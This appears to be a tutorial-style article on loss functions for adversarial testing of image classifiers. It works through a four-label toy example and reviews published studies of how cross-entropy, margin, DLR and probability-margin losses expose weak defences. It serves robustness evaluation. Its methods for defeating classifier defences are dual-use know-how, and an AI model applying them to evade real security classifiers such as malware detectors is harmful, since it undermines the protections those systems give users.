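# Targeted and Untargeted Misclassification Objectives for Testing Classifiers

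## Classifiers, test inputs and decision boundaries

A classifier is a program that gives each input one label from a fixed list. The input may be a photograph, an email or a computer file, and the labels may be the ten digits, a thousand kinds of object, or "malicious" and "benign". Many classifiers are neural networks. A training procedure fits a network's rule for labelling inputs to a large collection of examples that people have already labelled, so nobody writes the rule by hand.

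Researchers usually check a trained classifier by measuring its error rate on examples kept out of training. This rate is an average over the collected inputs, so a classifier can do very well on it and still fail on inputs that differ from those by too little for a person to notice. Researchers therefore also take an input that the classifier labels correctly and search for a small change that produces a wrong label. They can accept any wrong label or require a particular one, and the two searches can find quite different inputs.

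### From scores to decision regions

For each input, the classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for every label. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising the constant e (about 2.72) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The classifier returns the label with the highest logit, which is also the label with the highest probability, since a higher logit always means a higher probability. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 10 to every logit doesn't change them, but if one label's logit is one point higher than another's, its probability is e times as large. The difference between two labels' logits is their margin, and its sign shows which label has the higher score.

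For example, a toy classifier takes a pair of numbers (x₁, x₂) as input and assigns it one of four labels. The correct label in this example is A.

| Label | Logit | Logit at (0, 0) | Probability at (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 2 | 2 | 0.64 |
| B | 1 + x₁ | 1 | 0.24 |
| C | 4x₂ | 0 | 0.09 |
| D | −1 | −1 | 0.03 |

At (0, 0) the powers of e are 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 0.37, which sum to 11.48. The value for A is 7.39 divided by 11.48, or 0.64. B is the runner-up, the wrong label with the highest score.

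A label's decision region is the set of inputs that receive that label. A scores highest wherever x₁ is below 1 and x₂ is below 0.5, so its region extends indefinitely to the left and downward. The line x₂ = (1 + x₁)/4 divides the rest of the plane between C, above it, and B, below it. The three regions meet at (1, 0.5), where A, B and C all score 2. D has no region because its score of −1 is always lower than A's score of 2, so no search can find an input labelled D.

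A pairwise boundary is the set of inputs at which two labels tie for the highest score. At (0, 0.25), B and C both score 1, but A scores 2, so their tie doesn't affect the label and no boundary runs through that input. The boundaries here are straight lines because the logits are simple. A neural network's boundaries bend, and an image with thousands of pixels has thousands of directions in which to approach them, but the same definitions apply.

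### Seeds, budgets and the two kinds of search

The seed input is the correctly classified input from which a search starts, a usage that follows *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2018). The budget is the largest change to the seed that the test allows, in a stated measure of distance. Common measures include Euclidean length and the largest change to any single number in the input. In images, according to *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of attacks on machine learning, limits on either of these tend to blur all the pixels slightly, whereas a limit on the sum of the absolute changes concentrates the changes in a few pixels, like specks of salt and pepper. In the four-label example, the seed is (0, 0) and the budget is a Euclidean length of 0.7. The allowed inputs fill a disc that extends into C's region at the top but does not reach B's.

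An untargeted test searches for an input that the classifier gives any wrong label. A targeted test searches for an input that the classifier gives one specific wrong label, called the target label, which is chosen in advance. *Towards Robust Deep Learning with Ensemble Networks and Noisy Layers* (2020) describes both as searches with a set of acceptable labels, which contains only the target label in the targeted case and all the wrong labels in the untargeted case. Any targeted success is therefore also an untargeted success, but the reverse is not always true.

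An input is either misclassified or not, so the label alone does not show whether a search is getting closer to misclassification. In the example, the label stays A as x₂ rises from 0 to 0.4, although C's probability climbs from 0.09 to 0.32. Searches therefore optimise a surrogate loss, a smooth quantity that stands in for misclassification. The most familiar is cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability given to a label. At the seed, it is 0.44 for A and 3.44 for D. An untargeted search can raise the cross-entropy of the correct label, and a targeted search can lower that of the target label.

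The usual procedure is gradient search. The gradient lists the rate at which the loss changes as each number in the input changes. The search takes a small step in the direction that improves the loss, moves the new input back to the nearest allowed point if it exceeds the budget, and repeats. In the example, a step that landed on (0.6, 0.8) would have length 1 and be moved back to (0.42, 0.56). NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls this method projected gradient descent in its taxonomy of attacks.

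A gradient search can fail to find a misclassified input even when one exists within the budget, so a failed search does not show that there are none. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) separates the question of whether such an input exists from whether it can feasibly be computed.

The targeted search came first in work on deep networks. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) fixed a target label and looked for the shortest change to an image that would make the network return that label, with every pixel kept between 0 and 1. Because this problem is hard to solve exactly, they minimised a weighted sum of the change's length and the loss on the target label, and tuned the weight to find a short change that still worked. With changes that are hard to see, they got the image classifier AlexNet to label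 a series of unrelated pictures "ostrich". NIST credits Biggio and colleagues with an independent gradient method in the same year, for classifiers with two labels, where the only wrong label is automatically the target. A year later, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) dropped the target label. Their method takes a single step, moving every pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction raises the loss on the correct label. (The "targets" in their notation are the correct labels.) On handwritten digits, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1 and a step of 0.25, a simple softmax classifier was wrong 99.9% of the time, with an average confidence of 79.3%, which suggests that a high softmax probability does not guarantee a correct label.

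### When a changed label is an error

If a search changes the seed and the classifier's label changes, whether that is an error depends on what the new label is compared with. Diochnos and colleagues found three definitions of error in the literature. Let h be the classifier's label, c the true label, x the seed and x′ the changed input.

- **Prediction change:** h(x′) ≠ h(x). The new label differs from the one the classifier gave the seed.
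- **Error region:** h(x′) ≠ c(x′). The new label differs from the true label of the changed input.
- **Corrupted instance:** h(x′) ≠ c(x). The new label differs from the true label of the seed.

All three definitions coincide if the classifier labels the seed correctly and the change doesn't alter the true label. Then h(x), c(x) and c(x′) are the same label, so the comparisons are identical. The second condition, label preservation, means that people would still give the changed input its original label. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* that accurate classifiers and small changes nearly satisfy both conditions, so the definitions are almost interchangeable in practice.

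The definitions can disagree when the original input is misclassified. Suppose the four-label example starts from (0, 0.6) instead, with A still the correct label. C scores 2.4 there, so the classifier is already wrong. Moving to (0, 0.4) restores the label A, but the prediction-change definition counts this correction as an error. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) raises the same question of whether the original input should be called adversarial relative to its correctly classified neighbour. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) accepts the consequence that a change of zero is already adversarial when the original input is misclassified. Worse, as Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019) point out in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, a network that returns the same wrong label for every input passes a prediction-change test perfectly.

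If people would call every input above x₂ = 0.5 a C, moving the seed from (0, 0) to (0, 0.6) changes both the true label and the classifier's prediction from A to C. The classifier is right both times, but the prediction change and corrupted instance definitions still count an error. Diochnos and colleagues note that a classifier that agreed with the truth everywhere would have no error region to find, yet these two definitions could still rate it as fragile. The true label also matters in targeted tests. *SoK* (2024), a survey of what attackers know about the systems they attack, requires the target label to differ from the true label of the changed input. For example, if someone redraws a 5 until everybody reads it as a 6, a classifier that returns 6 is correct.

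The definitions can give very different results. Diochnos and colleagues calculated the difference for rules that answer yes only if every switch on a list is on, with the switches set at random. Suppose a learned rule lists 100 switches and the true rule lists 4. By their formulas, it takes 50 flips on average to change the learned rule's answer, but no more than 5 on average to reach an input where the answer is wrong. The learned rule almost always answers no, so turning on the true rule's 4 switches makes that answer wrong without changing it. A test that checks only whether the label changes will miss the error.

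The error-region definition is the one that matches the everyday meaning of a mistake, and Diochnos and colleagues argue that it should be the default. However, it requires the true label of a new input generated by the search, so Wang and colleagues call it typically unmeasurable and use the corrupted-instance definition instead.

Most testers deal with the problem by trying to satisfy both conditions. Correctly classified seeds are easy to find. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) starts with the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 (a standard set of small photographs), the 10,000 of its sister set CIFAR-100, and one image for each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet. It keeps only the images that the model under test classifies correctly, and counts an attack as successful only if it changes the predicted label. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024)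 includes both conditions in its definition and adds a true label for "nonsensical", so that making an image unrecognizable does not count as fooling the classifier.

Label preservation is harder to ensure. Testers mostly rely on a small perturbation budget, though *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* concedes that the usual distances are a poor measure of how similar images look to people. A few teams have checked labels with human participants. For *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), 349 online participants looked at original and altered digits and reported whether each was a digit, and which one. The great majority of the altered digits stayed recognisable, though the paper calls this result preliminary. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), three members of the research group each labelled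 2,629 altered CIFAR-10 images that had fooled a leading network, along with the unaltered versions. Each person therefore made 5,258 judgements for one network and one set of attacks, which partly explains why such checks are rare. Even these checks are approximate, as Goodfellow (2018) argues in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* that human labels may be the best available estimate of the truth in object recognition but do not define it.

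The four-label example avoids the difficulty by assuming that A is the correct label everywhere in the disc, so all three definitions give the same result for every input within the budget.

### Attackers and software testers

Security researchers and software testers use the same two objectives for different purposes. In security, the changed input is an attack, and the budget limits what the attacker can alter. Any wrong label may be enough to disrupt a system, but some attackers need a specific one, such as "benign" for malware. In security, "targeted" can also describe an attack on a particular user or set of samples, so *Wild Patterns* calls the targeted objective "error-specific" and the untargeted one "error-generic". It also recommends repeating a test at growing budgets and plotting how accuracy falls, because a classifier that is more accurate on unaltered inputs may lose accuracy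 faster as the budget grows.

Software testers want to know where a program's behaviour changes. For a function that adds two whole numbers, a tester tries five values of each argument: the smallest allowed, the next one up, an ordinary value, the one just below the largest, and the largest. This makes 25 combinations. An image classifier has no such list of limits, so *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) looks for inputs at which labels tie, or nearly tie, in confidence. Its targeted test converges on the boundary between the seed's label and another specified label. The untargeted version does not specify the second label in advance. The paper's formula gives each of n tied labels a confidence of 1/n, which is exact only if all other labels have zero confidence. At (0, 0.5) in the four-label example, A and C tie at 0.41 each, rather than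 0.5, because B and D have the remaining confidence.

The difference in purpose changes what counts as a good result. Weißl and colleagues don't limit how far a new input can be from the seed, because they want new inputs that a classifier ought to handle, and they regard small corruptions of old inputs as a separate test of robustness. They search for ambiguous inputs on the decision boundary, which are useless to an attacker until they cross it.

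## Untargeted tests: the correct label against the strongest wrong label

Whether an untargeted test has succeeded at a given input depends only on the runner-up, because no other wrong label can be ahead of the correct one unless the runner-up is too. The most direct surrogate loss is therefore the runner-up's logit minus the correct label's. If z(i) is the logit of label i, y is the correct label and r is the runner-up, the untargeted margin loss is

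margin loss = z(r) − z(y).

The loss is negative while the classifier is right, zero at a tie and positive once the classifier is wrong, so its sign alone determines whether the search has succeeded. Croce and Hein (2020) point out in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that if the budget contains any misclassified input, the maximum margin loss within the budget must be positive. They call this loss the CW loss after Carlini and Wagner, who compared seven objectives of this general kind in 2017. At the seed of the four-label example, the loss is 1 − 2 = −1.

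The formula needs both logits. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-examined thirteen published defences, methods meant to make classifiers harder to fool. One used a separate network to score each label and returned the label with the highest score. Its designers had tested it with a search that used only the highest wrong score as its loss. Adding the same amount to every score raises that loss without changing the label. The loss therefore failed Tramèr and colleagues' requirement of consistency, that a higher value always makes a stronger attack. They subtracted the strongest competing score and, among other changes, aimed at each wrong label separately. The share of inputs on which the defence held fell from 55% to 37%.

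Using the two labels' log-probabilities instead of their logits gives the same loss. If p(i) is the probability of label i, then log p(i) equals z(i) minus the logarithm of the softmax sum. That sum is the same for every label, so it cancels. At the seed, the log-probabilities of B and A are −1.44 and −0.44, and the difference is again −1. The difference between the plain probabilities, 0.237 − 0.644 = −0.407, always has the same sign as the margin loss but changes at different rates as the input moves.

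Cross-entropy on the correct label, −log p(y), has no threshold that separates correct classifications from misclassifications. The correct label can have a low probability and still be the most probable if many wrong labels share the rest. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) show in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* that, with K labels, cross-entropy can rise almost to log K when the classifier is right and can be as low as about log 2, or 0.69, when it is wrong. For four labels, log K is 1.39, so a value between 0.69 and 1.39 can occur whether the classifier is right or wrong.

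Two inputs inside the example's disc show this problem. At (0.48, 0.49), A scores 2 and C scores 1.96, so the classifier is right, and the cross-entropy is 0.96. At (−0.45, 0.51), C scores 2.04, so the classifier is wrong, but the cross-entropy is only 0.84 because B scores much lower there. If a test allowed only these two inputs, a search that maximised cross-entropy perfectly would return the first and miss the error. Le and colleagues credit Robey and colleagues (2024) with showing that maximising cross-entropy can miss a misclassified input within the budget. But cross-entropy is the usual starting point for a search, according to Tramèr and colleagues.

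### Which wrong labels affect the gradient

A gradient search uses only the loss's rates of change, so the losses matter mainly through their gradients. If ∇z(i) is the gradient of label i's logit, the gradient of the margin loss is

∇z(r) − ∇z(y).

No other label appears in it. In the example, A's logit is constant and B's rises by 1 for each unit of x₁, so the gradient at the seed is (1, 0), which points straight towards B.

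For cross-entropy, the first step is to write the loss in terms of logits: −z(y) plus the logarithm of the sum of e raised to each logit. The gradient of that logarithm is the average of all the logit gradients, weighted by their probabilities. Subtracting ∇z(y) and collecting terms leaves

sum over wrong labels i of p(i) × (∇z(i) − ∇z(y)).

Each bracket is the gradient of one wrong label's margin over the correct label. Cross-entropy therefore moves the input towards every wrong label, in proportion to the probability each already has. At the seed, B contributes 0.24 × (1, 0) and C contributes 0.09 × (0, 4). D contributes nothing because its logit never changes. The total is about (0.24, 0.35). C has little more than a third of B's probability, but its logit rises four times as fast, so the total points more towards C than B.

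The two gradients also change differently as the input moves away from the seed. If x₂ rises while x₁ stays at 0, C replaces B as the runner-up at x₂ = 0.25. The margin loss's gradient jumps from (1, 0) to (0, 4) at that point. The cross-entropy gradient changes smoothly, passing through (0.21, 0.82) where B and C have equal weight.

### When cross-entropy stops giving a direction

The weights in the cross-entropy gradient add up to 1 − p(y), the total probability of the wrong labels. When a classifier is very confident in the correct label, this total is close to zero, so the gradient nearly vanishes. This can happen without any change in the classifier's decisions. In the example, multiplying every logit by 20 preserves the order of the labels at every input, so the decision regions don't change. But the logits at the seed become 40, 20, 0 and −20, and B's probability drops from 0.24 to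 about 2 × 10⁻⁹. The cross-entropy gradient shrinks to roughly (4 × 10⁻⁸, 3 × 10⁻¹⁶), while the margin loss gradient grows to (20, 0).

The direction of the cross-entropy gradient has also changed, from mostly upwards at the original scale to almost exactly towards B, because C's probability has shrunk far more than B's. Dividing the original logits by 20 instead makes the probabilities almost equal, and the gradient of (0.013, 0.049) points even more steeply towards C. Scaling the logits doesn't change any predicted label, but it determines how far cross-entropy concentrates on the runner-up.

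A search that ignores the gradient's length and takes steps of a fixed size can still use a tiny gradient, but not one that is exactly zero. With a factor of 110 instead of 20, B's probability is about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁸, which is too small for standard 32-bit arithmetic to store, so the computer rounds it to zero. The gradient is then also zero, and the search has no direction to follow.

Croce and Hein observed this effect in a published CIFAR-10 network that seemed to resist attack. They ran 100 steps of gradient search on 1,000 test images, using the cross-entropy loss. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero, and the search found few misclassified inputs. They then divided the logits by 10, 100 and 1,000, which did not change the network's decisions. The search now found many more misclassified inputs, so the apparent resistance had come from the scale of the logits.

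### The difference-of-logits ratio

Croce and Hein proposed a loss that doesn't depend on the scale at all. Their difference-of-logits-ratio loss, or DLR, divides the margin loss by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits:

DLR = (z(r) − z(y)) / (highest logit − third-highest logit).

Adding a constant to every logit leaves both differences in DLR unchanged. Multiplying every logit by a positive number multiplies both differences by that number, which cancels in the ratio. DLR is therefore unchanged by either operation, as is the classifier's decision. Adding a constant also leaves the margin loss unchanged, but multiplying the logits scales it. If a search on the margin loss takes steps of a fixed size, this scaling affects the search only when the numbers become too large or too small for the computer to store accurately.

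DLR uses the third-highest logit in its denominator because the second-highest would make the loss constant wherever the classifier is right. At those inputs, the correct label has the highest logit and the runner-up has the second-highest, so DLR would divide their difference by itself and always equal −1, leaving nothing to improve. With the third-highest logit, DLR lies between −1 and 0 while the classifier is right and becomes positive only once it is wrong. (A version for targeted tests needs a slightly different denominator.) DLR comes close to zero when the top two labels nearly tie and the third is well behind, which Croce and Hein intended because such inputs are close to a change of label.

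However, the denominator pushes the search away from C, the only wrong label within the budget. At the seed, A leads B by 1 and C by 2, so DLR is −1/2. Near the seed, it equals −(1 − x₁)/(2 − 4x₂). Raising x₁ brings the loss closer to zero by shrinking the numerator. Lowering x₂ also brings it closer to zero, because C falls further behind and the denominator grows. The gradient at the seed is (0.5, −1), so a search that follows it moves away from C twice as fast as it moves towards B. This push weakens as B catches up with A. At (0.7, 0), for instance, the gradient is (0.5, −0.3).

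### The difference in probabilities

Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) returned to the difference between plain probabilities in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*. Their probability margin loss is p(r) − p(y). They show that its gradient is a weighted sum of two others:

p(y) × (gradient of −log p(y)) + p(r) × (gradient of log p(r)).

The first gradient, that of the cross-entropy, points towards every wrong label, while the second points towards the runner-up and away from all other labels. With equal weights, their sum would be the gradient of the margin loss, because the two losses add up to the difference in log-probabilities. With these unequal weights, labels other than the top two keep some influence, in proportion to p(y) − p(r). That influence shrinks as p(r) approaches p(y), and when the two are equal, the gradient points in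 the same direction as that of the margin loss. A search can therefore move towards several wrong labels early on and concentrate on one near the boundary.

At the seed, the probability margin loss is −0.41. Its gradient is (0.33, 0.14), which points in a direction between the gradients of the margin loss and cross-entropy. The table compares all four losses at the seed, before and after multiplying the logits by 20.

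| Loss | Value at (0, 0) | Gradient at (0, 0) | Gradient with logits × 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | −1 | (1, 0) | (20, 0) |
| Cross-entropy | 0.44 | (0.24, 0.35) | (4 × 10⁻⁸, 3 × 10⁻¹⁶) |
| DLR | −0.5 | (0.5, −1) | (0.5, −1) |
| Probability margin | −0.41 | (0.33, 0.14) | (8 × 10⁻⁸, 3 × 10⁻¹⁶) |

At the original scale, the margin loss points right, cross-entropy points up and to the right, and DLR points down and to the right. The last column also shows that the gradients of the probability margin and cross-entropy almost disappear when the classifier is very confident, because both losses depend on probabilities.

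### A large gap with an ordinary cause

Tramèr and colleagues found an unusually large difference in success rate between two losses in the published evaluation of a defence by Hu and colleagues (2019). The defence tries to detect altered inputs. It rejects an input if random noise changes the classifier's probabilities too much, or if a gradient search needs too many steps to change the label. Hu and colleagues reported that, with a budget of 0.1, a search using cross-entropy succeeded 8.5% of the time, while the same search using the margin loss succeeded more than 32% of the time.

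The difference is usually a few percentage points or less, so Tramèr and colleagues suspected an error in the code and inspected it. When the budget limits the change to each pixel, projected gradient descent normally uses only the sign of each entry in the gradient, so every pixel with a nonzero entry moves by the same amount. The code for this defence omitted that step, so the length of the gradient determined how far the input moved. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the cross-entropy gradient is often 10⁻⁵ or smaller when a classifier is confident, and can be as large as 1 when the top two labels are nearly tied. The gradient of the margin loss tends to vary by no more than a factor of ten.

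In the four-label example with its logits multiplied by 20, if each step is 0.1 times the raw gradient, one step on cross-entropy moves the input by about 4 × 10⁻⁹, while one step on the margin loss moves it by 2, which the search then cuts back to the budget. If every step has a length of 0.1 instead, the two searches move in almost the same direction from the seed. The gap between 8.5% and 32% is therefore mostly evidence about an unnormalised search, and it would be a mistake to expect a similar gap from a standard one.

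Another case in the same paper is harder to attribute to a single cause. One defence produced a highest logit near 0 and the rest near −200, which should make cross-entropy saturate badly. Dividing the logits by a large constant helped the attack only a little, lowering accuracy on attacked images from 24% to 18%. Tramèr and colleagues then noticed that the classifier compares an image's internal features with one fixed point for each label. A loss that directly measured the distance to those points brought accuracy below 0.5%. Fixing the scale was evidently not enough, because cross-entropy also poorly described how this classifier chose its labels.

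A defence built from many small classifiers passed its scores through a chain of exponentials and logarithms that magnified rounding errors. Tramèr and colleagues removed the unstable operations and replaced cross-entropy with the margin loss, and accuracy fell from a reported 57% to less than 20%. Because they made both changes together, we can't tell how much the new loss contributed. Trying every wrong label and repeating the search from different starting points brought accuracy below 5%.

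### Comparisons across many classifiers

Larger comparisons run the same search with different losses on many classifiers. They usually report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and for which the search finds no misclassified input. A lower figure means a more effective search, because every misclassified input it finds is a proven error.

Croce and Hein tested 43 published models designed to withstand small changes to every pixel. They used Auto-PGD, their version of gradient search, which halves its step size when progress stalls. Average robust accuracy was 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the margin loss and 48.53% with DLR. DLR's average advantage over the margin loss was small and disappeared with a fixed step size (50.47% against 50.42%). But on individual models, the margin loss did up to 21% worse than DLR and never more than 5% better.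 The choice of loss made little difference for models trained to resist changes of limited Euclidean length.

Gao, Wang and colleagues also found that the margin loss outperformed cross-entropy in *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (2022). With 20 steps of ordinary gradient search, the success rate on CIFAR-10 was 49.13% for the margin loss and 48.27% for cross-entropy. The gap was wider on photographs of house numbers, at 45.08% against 41.89%. Tramèr and colleagues would expect such modest differences from a search without errors.

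Xie and colleagues made the broadest comparison of the probability margin loss. They tested 29 of the highest-ranked models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of classifiers that resist attack, using 100 steps per search. On every model, the probability margin loss produced a lower robust accuracy than cross-entropy, DLR or the margin loss. The improvement over the best of the three ranged from 0.03 to 1.56 percentage points and tended to be larger for ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels. This may be because the loss considers several wrong labels at once, although Xie and colleagues did not isolate that cause.

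In the same paper, however, a loss called MIFPE, designed to limit the effect of rounding errors, beat the probability margin on 28 of the 29 models when both used ordinary projected gradient descent. The exception was one of the two models listed as "Mixing". The robust accuracies for four of the models show how much the ranking can change.

| Model tested by Xie and colleagues | Cross-entropy | DLR | Margin | Probability margin | MIFPE |
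|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RWRN-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.98% | 72.03% | 71.94% | 71.76% | 71.25% |
| Mixing, CIFAR-10 | 74.96% | 69.55% | 69.52% | 69.49% | 68.96% |
| ConvNeXt-L, ImageNet | 58.42% | 59.17% | 58.63% | 57.24% | 56.69% |
| Mixing, ImageNet | 67.55% | 61.05% | 59.79% | 59.20% | 62.53% |

Cross-entropy is almost eight points behind the margin loss on the last model but slightly ahead on ConvNeXt-L. It also beats DLR on 8 of the 11 ImageNet models. A tester would probably abandon cross-entropy after seeing only the two Mixing models but keep it after seeing only ConvNeXt-L.

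DLR and the margin loss also rank differently in the two large studies. Croce and Hein found that DLR did better on average, at least with Auto-PGD, but Xie and colleagues found that with ordinary gradient search the margin loss beat DLR on 28 of the 29 models they tested. The choice of models probably explains much of the difference. Croce and Hein included defences that disrupted gradients, against which a loss that ignores the scale of the logits is especially useful. The models that Xie and colleagues tested were already at the top of a leaderboard that uses strong attacks, so fewer of them are likely to disrupt gradients. For a model with ordinary logits, DLR's protection against rescaling has little value, but the third logit still affects the direction of the search.

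Even the advantage of plain probabilities over logits is uncertain. Gao and colleagues compared seven ways of scaling the difference between the correct label and one chosen wrong label on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Searches using the unscaled logit difference fooled the network on 5,219 images, compared with 5,172 for the difference in probabilities and 5,078 for DLR. Xie and colleagues found that probabilities did better than logits, but the tests differed because Gao and colleagues fixed the wrong label for each search. Taking other labels into account is less likely to help when the search has only one label to reach.

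### When a lower loss means a worse classifier

All of these comparisons count errors. Le and colleagues prove that it can be badly misleading to compare classifiers by the average loss that a search reaches instead, treating the one with the lower loss as more robust.

They study tests that limit the average change over a whole data set, so a search can change some inputs more than others. This limit is called a Wasserstein budget, after a measure of how far one collection of data must move to become another. Their results also cover the usual test, in which each input has its own fixed budget. They prove that a loss always ranks classifiers in the same order as their worst-case error rates only if, for each correct label, it has one fixed value for all right answers and a higher fixed value for all wrong ones. Such a loss is flat on either side of the boundary, which makes it useless for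 gradient search. Cross-entropy, the margin loss and DLR all fail the condition because their values vary even when the classifier is right.

Le and colleagues prove that, for each of these three losses and any budget above zero, there is a data set and a pair of classifiers for which the loss ranks the worse classifier as better. That classifier has a worst-case error rate as close to 100% as desired, while the other makes no errors within the budget.

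A classifier can have a lower average margin loss than another and still make more errors. Suppose there are 100 test inputs and no allowed change affects any logit. The first classifier is right on all of them by a margin of 0.1, so its average loss is −0.1. The second is wrong by 0.1 on 99 inputs and right by 100 on the last. Its average loss is (9.9 − 100)/100, or about −0.9, which is lower because the large margin on the one correct input outweighs the 99 small errors.

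Le and colleagues also found trained CIFAR-10 networks that ranked differently by error count than by cross-entropy. The margin loss can still guide a single search, where its sign shows whether the classifier is wrong. The problem arises when testers average the size of the loss over many inputs and treat the result as a measure of robustness.

The way a test limits changes can also affect which loss is more effective. Le and colleagues ran Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and with DLR, at the normal budget and at four times that budget, and then moved the misclassified inputs back towards their seeds. On one CIFAR-10 network with a fixed budget for each input, DLR was slightly more effective, reducing accuracy to 57.58% compared with 58.39% for cross-entropy. When the budget applied to the root mean square of the changes across the data set, cross-entropy was more effective, reducing accuracy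 to 36.42% compared with 40.59% for DLR. Cross-entropy also gave lower mean accuracy on all three groups of models (18 models in total), both with this budget and with a budget on the simple average of the changes.

### Using more than one loss

No loss in these studies is best for every model, search method and budget. So Croce and Hein combined four searches in AutoAttack, a fixed set that has become a common standard. One search uses cross-entropy, one uses DLR, and the other two use other methods. An input counts as an error if any of the four succeeds. They applied the set to more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, and in all but two cases robust accuracy was lower than the papers had reported. These results are evidence for the whole set, including its automatic step sizes, rather than for either loss alone.

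A weaker loss can still find errors that a stronger one misses. In the comparison by Gao and colleagues, which used 10,000 images, the difference in probabilities succeeded on 4 images where the unscaled logits failed, and DLR succeeded on 2. The gain was larger for the CIFAR-10 Mixing model in the study by Xie and colleagues. A two-stage search with the probability margin left robust accuracy at 68.43%, while ordinary gradient search with DLR was weaker alone, at 69.55%. Counting the successes of both lowered robust accuracy to 68.04%, because the DLR search found errors on about 39 images that the two-stage search had missed.

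Xie and colleagues then combined 17 searches, which lowered that model's accuracy to 67.07%. On their other nine CIFAR-10 models, the sixteen extra searches lowered accuracy by no more than 0.28 points. A good single search therefore usually comes close to what a large collection can find, but a tester cannot reliably tell in advance which models will be exceptions.

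## Targeted tests: a chosen label against the current prediction

The untargeted margin loss uses whichever wrong label currently scores highest, so that label can change as the input changes. A targeted test fixes the wrong label in advance. Researchers have used losses that compare its score with that of the correct label, the highest-scoring other label, or all the other labels at once. They call all three losses targeted, but only the comparison with the highest-scoring other label has a sign that shows whether the classifier returns the target label.

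### Three objectives with one name

If t is the target label and y the correct label, the three objectives are

target-versus-correct margin = z(t) − z(y)

target-versus-rest margin = z(t) − highest logit of any other label

target cross-entropy = −log p(t).

The goal of a search is to raise either margin or to lower the cross-entropy. At the seed of the four-label example, with C as the target, both margins are −2 because A is both the correct label and C's strongest competitor. The margins stay equal until another wrong label scores higher than A, which can't happen within the budget of 0.7. Without a budget, a search targeting C could reach (1.5, 0.55), where A scores 2, B scores 2.5 and C scores 2.2.

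| Objective, with C as the target | At (0, 0), labelled A | At (1.5, 0.55), labelled B | Value that guarantees success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target-versus-correct margin | −2 | 0.2 | Above 0: some wrong label |
| Target-versus-rest margin | −2 | −0.3 | Above 0: the target label |
| Target cross-entropy | 2.44 | 1.17 | Below 0.69: the target label |

C now scores higher than A, so the target-versus-correct margin is positive, and a search that stops at the first positive value stops here. But the classifier returns a third label, B, which makes this an escape. Only the target-versus-rest margin shows the failure, because it also compares C with B.

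A positive target-versus-correct margin still means that the classifier is wrong, because the target scores higher than the correct label. If the margin is negative, the classifier doesn't return the target, but it may return another wrong label. At (1.5, 0.4), for example, C's score is 0.4 below A's, but the classifier is wrong because it returns B.

The cross-entropy of 1.17 doesn't determine whether the classifier returns C. Below log 2, or 0.69, the target has more than half of the probability, so the classifier must return it. Above log K, or 1.39 for four labels, the target has less than an equal share, so the classifier must return another label. Between these values, an input that misses the target can have a lower cross-entropy than one that reaches it. At (3, 0.975), C's cross-entropy is 0.82, but the classifier returns B, which scores 4 to C's 3.9. At (0.9, 0.51), C's cross-entropy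 is 1.06, and the classifier returns C.

The objectives also pull the input in different directions. At (1.5, 0.55), the gradient of the target-versus-correct margin is (0, 4), which raises C and ignores B. The gradient of the target-versus-rest margin is (−1, 4), which raises C and lowers B. For the target cross-entropy, the direction that lowers the loss is

sum over all other labels i of p(i) × (∇z(t) − ∇z(i)).

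The target cross-entropy therefore pushes the target above every other label, weighting each by its probability. These weights add up to 1 − p(t), which is close to 1 when the classifier is confident in the correct label, so the gradient is strong at the start of a search, where the untargeted version can lose its gradient. With the example's logits multiplied by 20, the upward pull towards C at the seed is 80, compared with 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ for cross-entropy on the correct label. The target cross-entropy's gradient vanishes only after the target has nearly all the probability, which matters for tests that must carry over to another classifier.

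A tester who sees only the returned label can still tell the sign of the target-versus-rest margin, which is positive exactly when that label is the target. The tester cannot tell the sign of the target-versus-correct margin when the classifier returns a third label. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) describes a search that uses the sign of the target-versus-rest margin. The search starts from an image that already has the target label and repeatedly halves the interval between that image and the seed until it is next to the edge of the target's region. It then tries many small random changes and averages them, adding those that keep the target label and subtracting those that lose it. The average estimates the direction in which the margin rises, so the search steps in that direction and then returns to the edge.

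That edge may border a label other than the correct one. Suppose the search for C starts from (3, 1.2), where C scores 4.8 and B scores 4. On the straight line to the seed, C's region ends at about (1.67, 0.67), where C and B both score 2.67 and A scores 2. The first edge the search finds is therefore between B and C, although the seed's label is A.

### Going past the boundary

When the target-versus-rest margin is just above zero, the target barely wins. Carlini and Wagner, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2017), let the tester demand a larger lead. Their search minimises the size of the change together with the loss

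max(highest other logit − z(t), −κ).

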